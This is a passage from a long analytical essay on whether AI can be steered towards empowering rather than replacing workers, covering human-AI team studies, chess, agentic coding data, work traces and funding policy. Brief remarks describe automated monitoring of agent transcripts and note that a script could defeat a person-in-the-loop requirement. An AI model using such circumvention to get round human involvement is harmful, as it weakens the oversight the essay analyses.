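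The 2024 analysis found less discouraging results for creative work. Human-AI teams that wrote or drew something did slightly better than either partner alone, though the gain was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that such tasks are easy to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. That advantage could also disappear if models start to supply better ideas than people do.

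### Chess after the machines pulled ahead

These experiments compare different tasks at roughly the same time. With chess, we can follow one task over decades, as computers went from weaker than the best players to far stronger. Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess, the human-computer game that Gwern described, in 1998. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that human-machine teams in "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 outperformed both the best people and the best machines. The programs were already superhuman, but the players said they could identify where they had an advantage over the programs. So a skilled person can keep contributing for a while after the machine becomes the stronger player.

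In correspondence chess, players have days to consider each move and may use computers. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the winner of the 28th had four wins, no losses and 12 draws, and that 87 per cent of the games in the final were drawn. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd with only two more wins than losses, and one win came from a clerical error. Edwards had once beaten strong opponents by finding moves that engines of the time underrated, but strong tournaments now regularly end without a win.

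Two nearly perfect sides would probably draw most games anyway, so the many draws don't prove that the players contribute nothing. But being better at chess than one's opponent now gives a player very little advantage. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) describes the person in such a team as an "asymmetric error channel", with few chances to improve a superhuman move and many to spoil it.

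They add that people can end up contributing in a different way. They cite research on chess tournaments, which found that once strong engines were involved, ordinary playing strength predicted results less well, and skill at choosing, configuring and tuning the engines became important. People still had a role, but those who did well with engines were not necessarily those who had done well without them.

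A chess program that plays better without human help can still teach people. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a study in which researchers extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then played test positions better on their own. A stronger program can therefore be more empowering than a weaker one for someone who wants to improve at chess. Human involvement is a hindrance only when the aim is to produce the best move.

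### What accuracy leaves out

The reviewer formula assumes that every question has a right answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. But a patient might have to choose between a treatment that could add a year of life and one with milder side effects. A model may predict both outcomes better than any doctor, but the patient doesn't make the decision worse by preferring the gentler treatment. The same is true of a town deciding between a library and a swimming pool. In such cases a better model can give people better information and still leave the decision to them.

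Somebody also has to answer for the result. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that a company can't avoid this by having a second AI check the first, because someone must then verify the second, and the chain has to end with a person. The paper also shows that the total number of errors can increase even when accuracy on each case improves. If AI helps companies submit three times as many applications to a safety regulator, and better screening halves the regulator's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

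European law gives people some right to a human decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, on human intervention in automated decisions, and Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight. Under the paper's two conditions for real control, the system has to respond to a person's reasons, and its behaviour has to trace back to someone who understood it and could influence it. A clerk who approves 500 claims an hour does not have real control under either condition.

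*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that oversight can work for a narrow tool that produces a score, because an officer can weigh the score against everything else they know. A general model does the officer's analysis, and checking that analysis properly takes the time and expertise that the police force hoped to save by buying the model.

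Better design may not solve this problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. People can therefore keep the formal right to decide after they have lost the ability to use it well. That right is more secure when the decision depends on what people want than when they are only checking whether the machine is correct.

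### From suggested lines to delegated projects

Software engineers have gone through these changes sooner than most workers. Their tools have developed in roughly three stages, although many programmers still use tools from all three.

| Stage | What the programmer does | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested lines, from 2021 | Writes the program and accepts or rejects each suggestion | Completes the next line or block |
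| Supervised agents, from 2025 | Describes a change, steers and reviews the result | Edits files, runs tests and fixes errors |
| Delegated projects, by 2026 | Sets a goal and reviews finished changes | Finds problems, plans and works for hours |

Anthropic (2025) measured part of this shift in its own staff's use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions the agent took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 per session, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Design and planning grew from 1 to 10 per cent of the agent's use.

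Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a larger study of outside users, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

Knowing the subject still helped. Users who seemed to be novices at the task reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for those rated intermediate or better. Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else. An accountant who understands exactly what a script must do can now get it written. This clearly gives the accountant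 more agency, but it also makes the programmer's skill less scarce. Claude models judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, so a user who gives clear instructions and confirms the result may look more expert and more successful.

By October 2026 an engineer could hand a project to a model at the end of the day. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes leaving Google's model for 11 hours to find and fix slow code. The engineers released two of its optimisations, one of which cut the preparation time for long sessions by about 40 per cent, and rejected four others in review. The reviewers still did a great deal, unlike the clerk with the 98 per cent accurate model.

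### Who directs the work

Figures from the leading laboratories give different impressions depending on whether they measure who writes the code or who directs the work. Anthropic said Claude was writing 80 per cent of its code in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September the share had passed 90 per cent, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

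Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, sets out a way to track AI's share of the company's AI research and development. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent, but did none of the work fully autonomously. Claude models estimated these figures from a sample of about 15,000 tasks.

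Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports a similar pattern at Google DeepMind, where AI wrote most of the production code but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The two companies measured different things, so their figures can't be used to tell which has automated more. Both sets of figures suggest that AI can take over nearly all of a person's typing while the person still directs much of the work.

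It is less certain that people will keep setting the direction. The Next Web also reports an Anthropic test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. If it keeps rising, the reviewer calculation will apply to planning as well as to code.

Monitoring is partly automated too. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the most serious go to a person. This monitoring is for dangerous behaviour and is separate from code review. People couldn't do it all by hand, but automating it means that software mostly determines what the human overseers see.

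### What the engineers gained and lost

Anthropic's 2025 study also asked staff how they felt about the change, surveying 132 engineers and researchers in August and interviewing 53 of them. Staff estimated that 27 per cent of their work with Claude would not have been done without it. Engineers who had never built an interface could now make one, and one researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to a problem. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20 per cent of their work to Claude.

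Others described losses, such as no longer picking up knowledge by accident while debugging and getting fewer questions from junior colleagues. Several worried about what the study calls the "paradox of supervision", that supervising Claude requires the coding skills people may lose by relying on it. One engineer said it felt like coming to work every day "to put myself out of a job".

On this evidence, the engineers gained agency over what they could build but lost some control over how they built it. For most of them, this was probably a good trade in 2025, because they still chose the projects and could recognise bad work. But they had volunteered to answer their own employer's questions about its own product, and their answers were not anonymous. The survey also predates the sharp rise in AI-led work in 2026. An engineer who now spends the day approving changes they don't fully understand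 may produce much more but have less say in what they produce.

The distinction between automation and augmentation also fits this kind of work less well. In MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, Kellogg and Ramakrishnan (2026) argue that it made sense when AI helped with single tasks, but that people now increasingly supervise agents that run large parts of a workflow. Doctorow's distinction between centaurs and reverse centaurs still applies to these supervisors, however.

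### Recording work to automate it

A work trace records the steps an accountant takes to prepare a set of accounts: what was on the screen, what the accountant typed or clicked, and what happened next. The finished accounts show few of these steps. Developers can train a model on the traces to predict the accountant's action in each situation. They can then have the model attempt similar jobs and reward it when the result passes a check, so it may eventually do better than the people it imitated.

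Programmers have left a large public archive of such steps, but most other professions have not, so companies are now paying for traces or collecting their own. Unger and Narayanan describe a "quiet gold rush" and name Mercor as a company devoted to gathering traces. They also cite an April 2026 TechCrunch report that Meta would record its employees' keystrokes to train its AI models. In their view, Meta is studying its staff in order to replace them.

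Keystrokes alone record only part of an expert's work. A lawyer who deletes a clause leaves a record of the deletion, but not of the phone call that prompted it. Companies that pay experts can also ask them to explain their choices. Unwritten knowledge has protected experienced workers, and such records threaten that protection.

An assistant can collect this material while it helps. Each time the insurance clerk corrects the model, the developer gets a mistake paired with a better answer. Suppose the model starts at 70 per cent accuracy, and the developer trains it until it no longer makes the mistakes the clerk caught. Its accuracy rises to 85 per cent, and the clerk's contribution falls from 11.5 percentage points to about 3. After another round, the model reaches 92.5 per cent and the clerk makes the results slightly worse. Real training would be less tidy, since the developer would also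 have to filter out the clerk's own mistakes. But the example shows how a tool that depends on human judgment can collect the data that makes that judgment less useful.

Who controls the record affects who gains from it. A paid expert at least sells the record knowingly, while an employee may have little choice. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) proposes giving each person a model trained on their own data, which only they control and which earns money for them. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs to build such models. This could help people whose knowledge is rare. But if 10,000 clerks each own a model that knows roughly the same things, competition would probably push the price of the models' work down towards the cost of computing.

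### Is the choice a false one?

The strongest claim about where AI development leads comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the choice between agents that automate entire jobs and tools that assist people is a "false choice". They think developers can only decide whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. Their argument has three premises, and each needs its own evidence.

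Full automation can do things that assistance can't. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will assist people in the short run, but they attribute this only to its limited abilities.

Countries and companies that refuse such a large advantage will fall behind those that take it. Governments may delay or regulate the technology, but they won't manage to do without it.

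If one group holds back, another will soon make the same thing. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

Drago calls this outlook "technocalvinism", after the Calvinist doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. He argues that people have steered technology before. Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. He sees a race between people building coordination technology and human-empowering AI, and others trying to make human labour worthless.

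### The argument and the historical record

Energy is the best test of the usefulness premise because both sides cite it. Barnett and colleagues say that governments could restrict nuclear power only because coal, oil and gas did nearly the same job. Drago replies that people can create a substitute where none exists. Solar and wind power were once too expensive to compete, but governments and investors supported them until they became cheap. Drago thinks empowering AI could follow the same path, because people will pay for tools that keep them employable and a growing market would lower the cost.

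The example shows that a technology's competitiveness isn't fixed in advance. But it transfers badly to AI in one respect, because a solar panel delivers the same electricity as a coal plant without fuel, while an assistant for accountants still needs an accountant, whose pay doesn't fall as the software gets cheaper. As models get cheaper and better, so does the automated rival. Drago's claim that assistance was more useful than automation rested partly on the clumsy agents of 2025, and that evidence is already out of date. He concedes that assistance may not stay competitive on every task, and that its market could collapse if too many customers lose their incomes first.

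So the usefulness premise is strong for work where people want only the result, such as a clean room or a correct ledger, but weak where they value making the choice themselves or dealing with another person.

Barnett and colleagues support the competition premise with the example of nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. They also cite American limits on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s as the software spread online, and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded. These cases show how hard it is to contain something that people can copy. The encryption case applies well to AI models that anyone can download, but less well to training new ones, which requires large data centres that are difficult to hide.

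The nuclear case is also more mixed than they suggest. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the world's stockpile is far below its Cold War peak. Countries competed fiercely and still agreed on limits, which supports Kulveit's point about coordination. But they didn't give up the weapons, and automation differs from nuclear weapons because an employer gains from it every day without having to threaten anyone.

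Barnett and colleagues find human cloning the hardest case. They answer that cloning would take decades to bring a competitive advantage, so its absence after one generation is weak evidence against their theory. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any technology people declined wasn't decisive enough. The objection is fair as long as nobody states beforehand how large and how quick an advantage must be to count as decisive. But full automation would probably meet any reasonable standard, so setting one wouldn't remove the worry.

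The wheel is Drago's best evidence against repeated invention. People in ancient Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and built long paved roads, but had no carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts, and that the Incas loaded their llamas instead of harnessing them. The case shows that a society can know of a useful device for centuries without adopting it. But these societies had no rivals with carts until the Spanish arrived, while AI companies watch each other constantly.

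Simultaneous inventions show that an idea was ready, but they don't show that its timing was fixed. Drago mentions Google's decision to publish the research behind today's language models and OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT, which most people at OpenAI did not expect to succeed. Somebody else would probably have done both eventually, but those choices helped set off the present investment boom. The Apollo programme also put people on the Moon much earlier than ordinary markets would have. Governments stopped paying for landings after 1972, and nobody went back for decades, so pushing a technology ahead of demand may work only while somebody keeps paying.

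The cases suggest that a permanent worldwide refusal to automate is unlikely, but they don't show that no one can control when inventions arrive or in what order. Barnett and colleagues treat a delay of one generation as too short to matter much to their theory, but it would cover the rest of most current workers' careers.

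## Can development be steered towards empowering AI?

Funders, companies and governments can steer AI towards empowering people to some extent. The methods most likely to work change the products built on general models, what schools and hospitals buy, and what employers may do with AI, rather than the models themselves. Improving the general models usually advances human-replacing AI too, and sometimes advances it more than human-empowering AI.

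### Changing the order of inventions

Most plans of this kind draw on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom doubted that governments could completely ban a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biology, for example, governments would promote vaccines and sensors while delaying the spread of biological weapons. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen argues that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He thinks an imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as house locks are worth having even though they wouldn't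 stop a determined burglar.

The strategy assumes that the technologies are separable. Vaccine research shares some biology with weapons research, but a country can stockpile vaccines without stockpiling weapons. Bostrom called developments that help attackers and defenders equally "neutral" for security, unless responsible countries make them. Much of the progress in general models is close to neutral, because it improves both AI that empowers people and AI that replaces them.

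Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, worked out the idea in more detail, with low-emission energy as their model. They distinguish three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from a harmful one:

- Safety technologies modify the harmful technology. For AI agents, an approval step before any payment would be an example.
- Defensive technologies protect people without modifying it, as a tool that helps a union analyse an employer's automation plans might do.
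- Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. The imagined AMT Assistant, which works with trained aircraft mechanics, is a substitute for the Automator, which makes their training unnecessary.

The approach works only if somebody can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has started to spread. But an improved model can run the Automator as well as the Assistant, a weakness of AI substitutes that low-emission energy doesn't share.

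### Plans for human empowerment

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned Bostrom's idea into a programme he called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as protection against airborne disease, secure software and tools for checking claims. He prefers technologies that don't put a central authority in charge. He also suggested that people might keep real agency alongside superhuman AI by working more closely with machines, eventually through brain-computer interfaces.

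This programme assumes that people can tell defence from attack in each field. Air filters are defensive, but a tool that finds security flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Brain-computer interfaces are even harder to classify. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call them obviously defensive, because they could strengthen human thinking, and others call them obviously offensive, because a company or government could use them to control people. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an online essay that builds on these ideas, raises the possibility of technologies that work only while somebody is using them for defence. The equivalent for empowerment would be an assistant that works only while a person takes part, though a script that types "continue" after every step would probably defeat this restriction.

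In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the idea directly to human empowerment. Like *Gradual Disempowerment*, the essays compare AI with oil wealth. Drago and Laine want to prevent AI disasters without centralising control, spread AI that augments people, and strengthen democratic institutions.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago expects a "countermarket" for augmenting AI. A harmful technology creates demand for something that offsets the harm, much as McDonald's helps to sell the weight-loss drug Ozempic. A few researchers could also make a difference, because talent is so scarce that Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars and was turned down. Drago's plan doesn't require a separate kind of model, but it does require automated systems to keep some weaknesses that a person with good tools can make up for, at least until the countermarket is established.

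Of these plans, Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, assumes the least separability. They accept that general progress in AI will drive most applications and that companies will soon build the valuable ones, but think extra effort could speed up a fashionable application by weeks or months and a neglected one by many months or even years. They want to speed up tools for forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation and checking compliance with treaties. When AI is advancing quickly, a few months could determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger. Speeding up a tool also doesn't require the agreement that is usually needed to delay a harmful one.

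But protecting people is different from empowering them. Forethought also wants to automate AI safety research, which would take over the work of safety researchers. An AI arms inspector could make a treaty possible while replacing human inspectors. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn that coordination tools could help a small group seize power.

### Measuring spillover

Suppose empowering capability is at 50 and replacing capability is at 100 on a common scale. A project adds 10 points to empowering capability, but its spillover adds 15 to replacing capability, bringing them to 60 and 115. The gap has widened from 50 to 55, but the ratio of replacing to empowering capability has improved from 2.0 to about 1.9. The table shows how the result depends on the size of the spillover.

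| Spillover from a 10-point empowering gain | Gap afterwards (50 before) | Ratio afterwards (2.0 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 45 | 1.75 |
| 15 points | 55 | 1.92 |
| 25 points | 65 | 2.08 |

The gap narrows only if the spillover is smaller than the empowering gain. The ratio improves as long as the spillover is less than twice that gain, because replacing capability started twice as high.

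Which measure matters depends on the decision that the capabilities affect. If each point stands for $1,000 of annual profit from a job, an employer's extra profit from replacing the worker rises from $50,000 to $55,000, so the wider gap gives the employer more reason to replace the worker. In a contest for influence, such as lobbying, each side's share of the total may matter more. People's share would rise slightly, from 50 out of 150 (33.3 per cent) to 60 out of 175 (34.3 per cent). The gap also depends on the units testers choose. If they doubled every empowering score, both capabilities would start at 100, and the same project would put empowering AI ahead by 120 to 115.

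For plans like Forethought's, time is more useful than either measure. Suppose that without the project, empowering capability would grow by 5 points a year and replacing capability by 20. A tool that helps workers bargain together becomes useful at 60, and employers can manage without most of their staff at 140. At those rates, both would happen in two years. With the project, the bargaining tool is ready immediately and employers reach 140 in 15 months. Workers then have the tool for 15 months before employers can do without most of them, but that point comes nine months sooner. The project is worthwhile if workers can use those 15 months to win lasting protections, and probably harmful if they can't.

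These figures change if the spillover would have happened anyway. If other companies would have produced all 15 points themselves, the levels without the project would have been 50 and 115. The project then helps on both measures, narrowing the gap from 65 to 55 and lowering the ratio from 2.3 to 1.9.

But the benefit might also have happened without the project. Suppose other companies would have produced 10 of the 15 points of spillover and 8 of the 10 points of empowering capability. Without the project, empowering capability would then have stood at 58 and replacing capability at 110, a gap of 52 and a ratio of 1.90. With the project, they stand at 60 and 115, a gap of 55 and a ratio of 1.92, which is slightly worse on both measures. A funder who discounts the spillover because "somebody else would have done it" has to discount the benefit for the same reason. Often somebody else would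 have done it only a year later, in which case the project still causes a year of spillover.

### What can be steered at each level

General models are shared by both kinds of AI, but people can still steer several things built on or around them.

| Level | Example | Does it still work if the model is shared? |
|---|---|---|
| Model research | Faster replies and readable steps | Partly, because agents benefit too |
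| Training goals | Rewarding a model for leaving choices to the user | Yes, until whoever controls the model retrains it |
| Evaluation | Testing people and AI together | Yes, if testers also measure the AI alone |
| Defaults | A study mode that gives hints | Yes, for users who don't switch it off |
| Purchasing | A school contract that keeps teachers in charge | Yes, within the school |
| Taxes | The same tax rate on staff and software | Yes, while their costs are close |
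| Worker voice | A union agreement on how managers use AI | Yes, while workers have bargaining power |
| Law | A right to a human decision | Yes, if the person has time to decide properly |

Public money has limited influence on model research. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the American government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, while industry hired nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. They think $3 billion is enough to make a difference. That seems right for research on how people and AI work together, but the sum is small compared with what companies spend on their largest models. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, add that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with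 bad ones. They recommend also helping society adapt to AI.

Evaluation can steer research cheaply, because developers try to score well on tests. Forethought notes that the ideal test would lead to improvement on the chosen task but not on others, though a test can still be useful with some spillover. The risk of spillover is high if developers can use the test as an automatic training signal for agents. Forethought also suggests improving user interfaces, building trusted brands and preparing institutions to adopt useful tools. These probably cause the least spillover, since a clearer interface or a town council that knows how to use forecasts doesn't help an agent working unattended.

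Governments have far more influence as customers. Acemoglu and colleagues report that public insurance programmes paid for 43 per cent of the $4.9 trillion in US health care spending in 2023, and that public money covers 92 per cent of school spending. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records, and the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than a decade. But spreading a technology doesn't guarantee that it empowers its users, and many American doctors complain about how much of the day they spend filling in those records.

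Taxes can influence whether employers automate, without anyone having to classify AI tools. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages plus 25 per cent tax, or $110 in software plus 5 per cent tax. The employer pays $125 for the worker or $115.50 for the software, so it automates, even though the software is more expensive before tax. With a 15 per cent tax on both, the worker costs $115 and the software $126.50, so the worker keeps the task. If the software's price falls to $60, the employer automates under either system. Raising the tax on software would also make software that helps workers more expensive, so cutting the tax on wages would be a better way to close the gap between the two rates.

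Hollywood writers gained a say in how AI is used through their 2023 strike. The agreement that ended it lets a writer use AI with the studio's consent, but the studio can't require it. Writers and studios can use the same chatbot, so the agreement affects who decides whether writers use AI, but not what AI gets built. Workers who are easier to replace than screenwriters may struggle to win similar terms.

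### Nine policies and two groups

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* proposes nine policies, many of which use these methods. Tadepalli, who argues that AI's effect on workers depends on the economy, sorts most of the nine into policies that try to change the technology and policies that change the incentives to automate.

| Policy proposed by Acemoglu and colleagues | What the government would do | Tadepalli's group |
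|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to favour tools that support staff | Technology |
| Expertise in government | Hire AI specialists to advise agencies | Not sorted |
| Research grants | Fund work on collaboration between people and AI | Technology |
| Competitions | Offer prizes instead of specifying a product in advance | Technology |
| Tax reform | Tax hiring and training like equipment and software | Incentives |
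| Competition policy | Stop dominant firms from buying or crushing rivals | Incentives |
| Worker voice | Give workers and unions a say in how employers use AI | Incentives |
| Protection of expertise | Give workers rights over data about their skills | Incentives |
| Looser licensing | Let less specialised workers do more with AI tools | Incentives |

Tadepalli thinks the incentive policies are coherent and expects some of them to be necessary. But he sees them as ways to share AI's gains with workers, and calls it a "rhetorical trick" to present them as a good kind of AI that fixes the problems of a bad kind. This is a fair criticism of the name, but the policies could still leave workers with more income and more say.

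Some of the policies would also help certain workers at the expense of others. Looser licensing would let nurse practitioners use AI to do more of what doctors do, and the American Medical Association has resisted similar changes for decades. Protecting expertise by letting employees refuse to have their work recorded would make it harder for employers to train AI to replace them. But the collaborative agents that Unger and Narayanan want also depend on such records. A right to decide how a company uses the records would therefore serve workers better than a ban on collecting them.

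Acemoglu later proposed a shorter list of policies in a July 2026 essay, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He recommends equal tax rates on labour and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and markets where experts can sell high-quality data. Only the subsidies would require officials to choose particular tools.

There is little experience to show how well any of this works. In 2021, Katya Klinova's *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity* described steering AI away from excessive automation as difficult and largely untried.

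### Can officials recognise a worker-friendly tool?

Tadepalli's main objection to the technology policies is that nobody can certify a tool as worker-friendly in advance, a point he also made about the patent examiners' search tool. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that planners lack the specialised knowledge and up-to-date market information to choose winning technologies or foresee their long-run effects, and that businesses are better placed to do so. EIG's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* adds that officials who review grant applications don't currently ask how a technology will affect the demand for labour.

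The objection is strong for research grants, because researchers can't control what employers do with the results, but it is weaker for public purchasing. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a teaching tool that uses pupils' answers to short quizzes to identify what each pupil finds difficult, then suggests groups and lesson plans, which the teacher can ignore. A school could use it to give small groups more attention or to put 40 pupils in each class. The authorities that buy the tool also have a large say over class sizes. Nobody has to certify the software in advance, because they can include staffing in the plan, check the results after a year and cancel the contract if teachers have lost control.

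Unger and Narayanan avoid the problem differently, with a "bottom-up, market-driven approach" to steering AI. They say that attempts at automation have disappointed a small but growing number of businesses, which are becoming interested in collaboration. Computer scientists have neglected the technical problems of making collaborative tools, partly for cultural reasons, and solving those problems would give these businesses better tools to buy. Customers would then judge the tools by using them, so officials wouldn't have to predict which ones are good for workers.

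This is a good answer to the claim that planners know too little. But the customers are mostly employers, who will choose collaborative tools when they are profitable, and these may not stay profitable as models improve. Some firms may also automate to weaken workers' bargaining power, even when this lowers productivity, as Acemoglu and colleagues argue. A market-led approach could therefore spread collaborative tools that benefit employers but miss some that would mainly benefit workers. It would work better alongside tax reform and a stronger say for workers, which change what employers find profitable.

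There is also a case for relying more on redistribution. *Steering Technological Progress*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, uses a theoretical model to compare steering with redistribution. In the model, steering is more valuable where social safety nets work badly. As technology makes labour less valuable, steering becomes more desirable at first, but past a certain point it becomes less effective and governments should shift towards redistribution. The right policy therefore depends partly on how fast AI advances. In his July essay, Acemoglu predicts that AI will be able to take over less than 5 per cent of work completely in the next ten years, which would leave plenty of time for steering. If that forecast is much too low, governments should prepare for redistribution now.

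Redistribution replaces lost income but not lost influence, so policies that give people a say over how companies and governments use AI would still matter once steering AI development no longer protected jobs.

### When the label covers general capability work

A plan to favour empowering AI can also backfire by making work that mostly advances general models look respectable. In an early example, Bostrom's original paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth developing early, because it could help people deal with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen points out that this makes work on superintelligence an example of differential technological development, and suspects that few people would still agree. In 2002 more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI, so popular fears of the time may have influenced which technologies counted as protective.

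The same reasoning could justify almost any AI research as empowering. A smarter model is a better tutor, doctor's assistant and legal adviser, so a laboratory could truthfully say its next general model will help millions of people. But that would be true of every general model, so it gives a funder no reason to support that model in particular. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) uses a more helpful standard, based on how close an application is to core AI progress. It describes automated negotiation tools as peripheral. Training a model to reason better so that it can negotiate would be much closer to the core.

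Funding for human-empowering AI can indirectly pay for human-replacing AI, even when the funded technology isn't useful for replacing people. If a company would have paid for a tutoring feature anyway, a $5 million grant for the feature frees $5 million for its AI agents. A start-up can also change direction after the grant ends. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that start-ups tend to build products they can sell to the dominant firms, or that might lead one of those firms to acquire them. For example, a start-up that spent three years recording how nurses and an AI make decisions together would own data that a hospital automation firm might want.

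Nielsen is also concerned that differential technological development treats more technology as the cure for technology, and so moves power towards the people who build it. A programme that funds engineers to empower nurses could move power towards the engineers if it gives nurses no control over the money.

### What evidence a funder could demand

A funder can ask an applicant to measure spillover directly. If a project produces new training data for a customer service assistant, for example, the applicant could train two copies of the same model, one with the data and one without, and test each copy both with support staff and alone. If the data raised the share of queries that staff resolved with the assistant from 60 to 70 per cent, and the share that the AI resolved alone from 50 to 52 per cent, the spillover would be 2 points for every 10 points of benefit. If the share that the AI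 resolved alone rose to 65 per cent instead, the funder would have paid mainly for automation. Because empowerment can't be measured on a single scale, the applicant should also report which decisions the staff made, how well they worked without the assistant a few weeks later, and whether anyone else lost influence.

Evidence about what would have happened anyway is harder to get. Applicants could list similar products that companies have announced, and the funder could check two years later whether competitors had built the same product. A funder with many good applications could choose by lottery among those it rated about equally, then compare the projects it funded with those it didn't. Even a few dozen projects might be enough to show whether the grants sped up development.

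To see how long a tool is likely to stay empowering, the funder could hire an independent engineer to spend a week trying to make it work without people. If the engineer succeeds in an afternoon, the funder should rely on contracts rather than the design. A contract could, for example, prohibit the grant holder and any later owner from using the project's data to train unattended agents. The funder would have to be willing to enforce it in court.

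Nielsen recommends that evaluators from diverse backgrounds regularly reassess whether a line of work still reduces risk. It would make sense to retest AI tools whenever the developer switches to a new model, since the new model could make the staff unnecessary even if nothing else about the product changes. The funder could hold back part of the grant until the tool passes.

A small charity can't pay for all of this, and a $50,000 project to improve an interface doesn't need it. Projects that improve models or collect records of professional work carry the greatest risk of spillover, so they should face the heaviest demands. Training teachers to question an AI's suggestions, or helping a union negotiate over scheduling software, carries much less risk. Such projects contain little new AI, so a funder looking for technical breakthroughs could easily overlook them.
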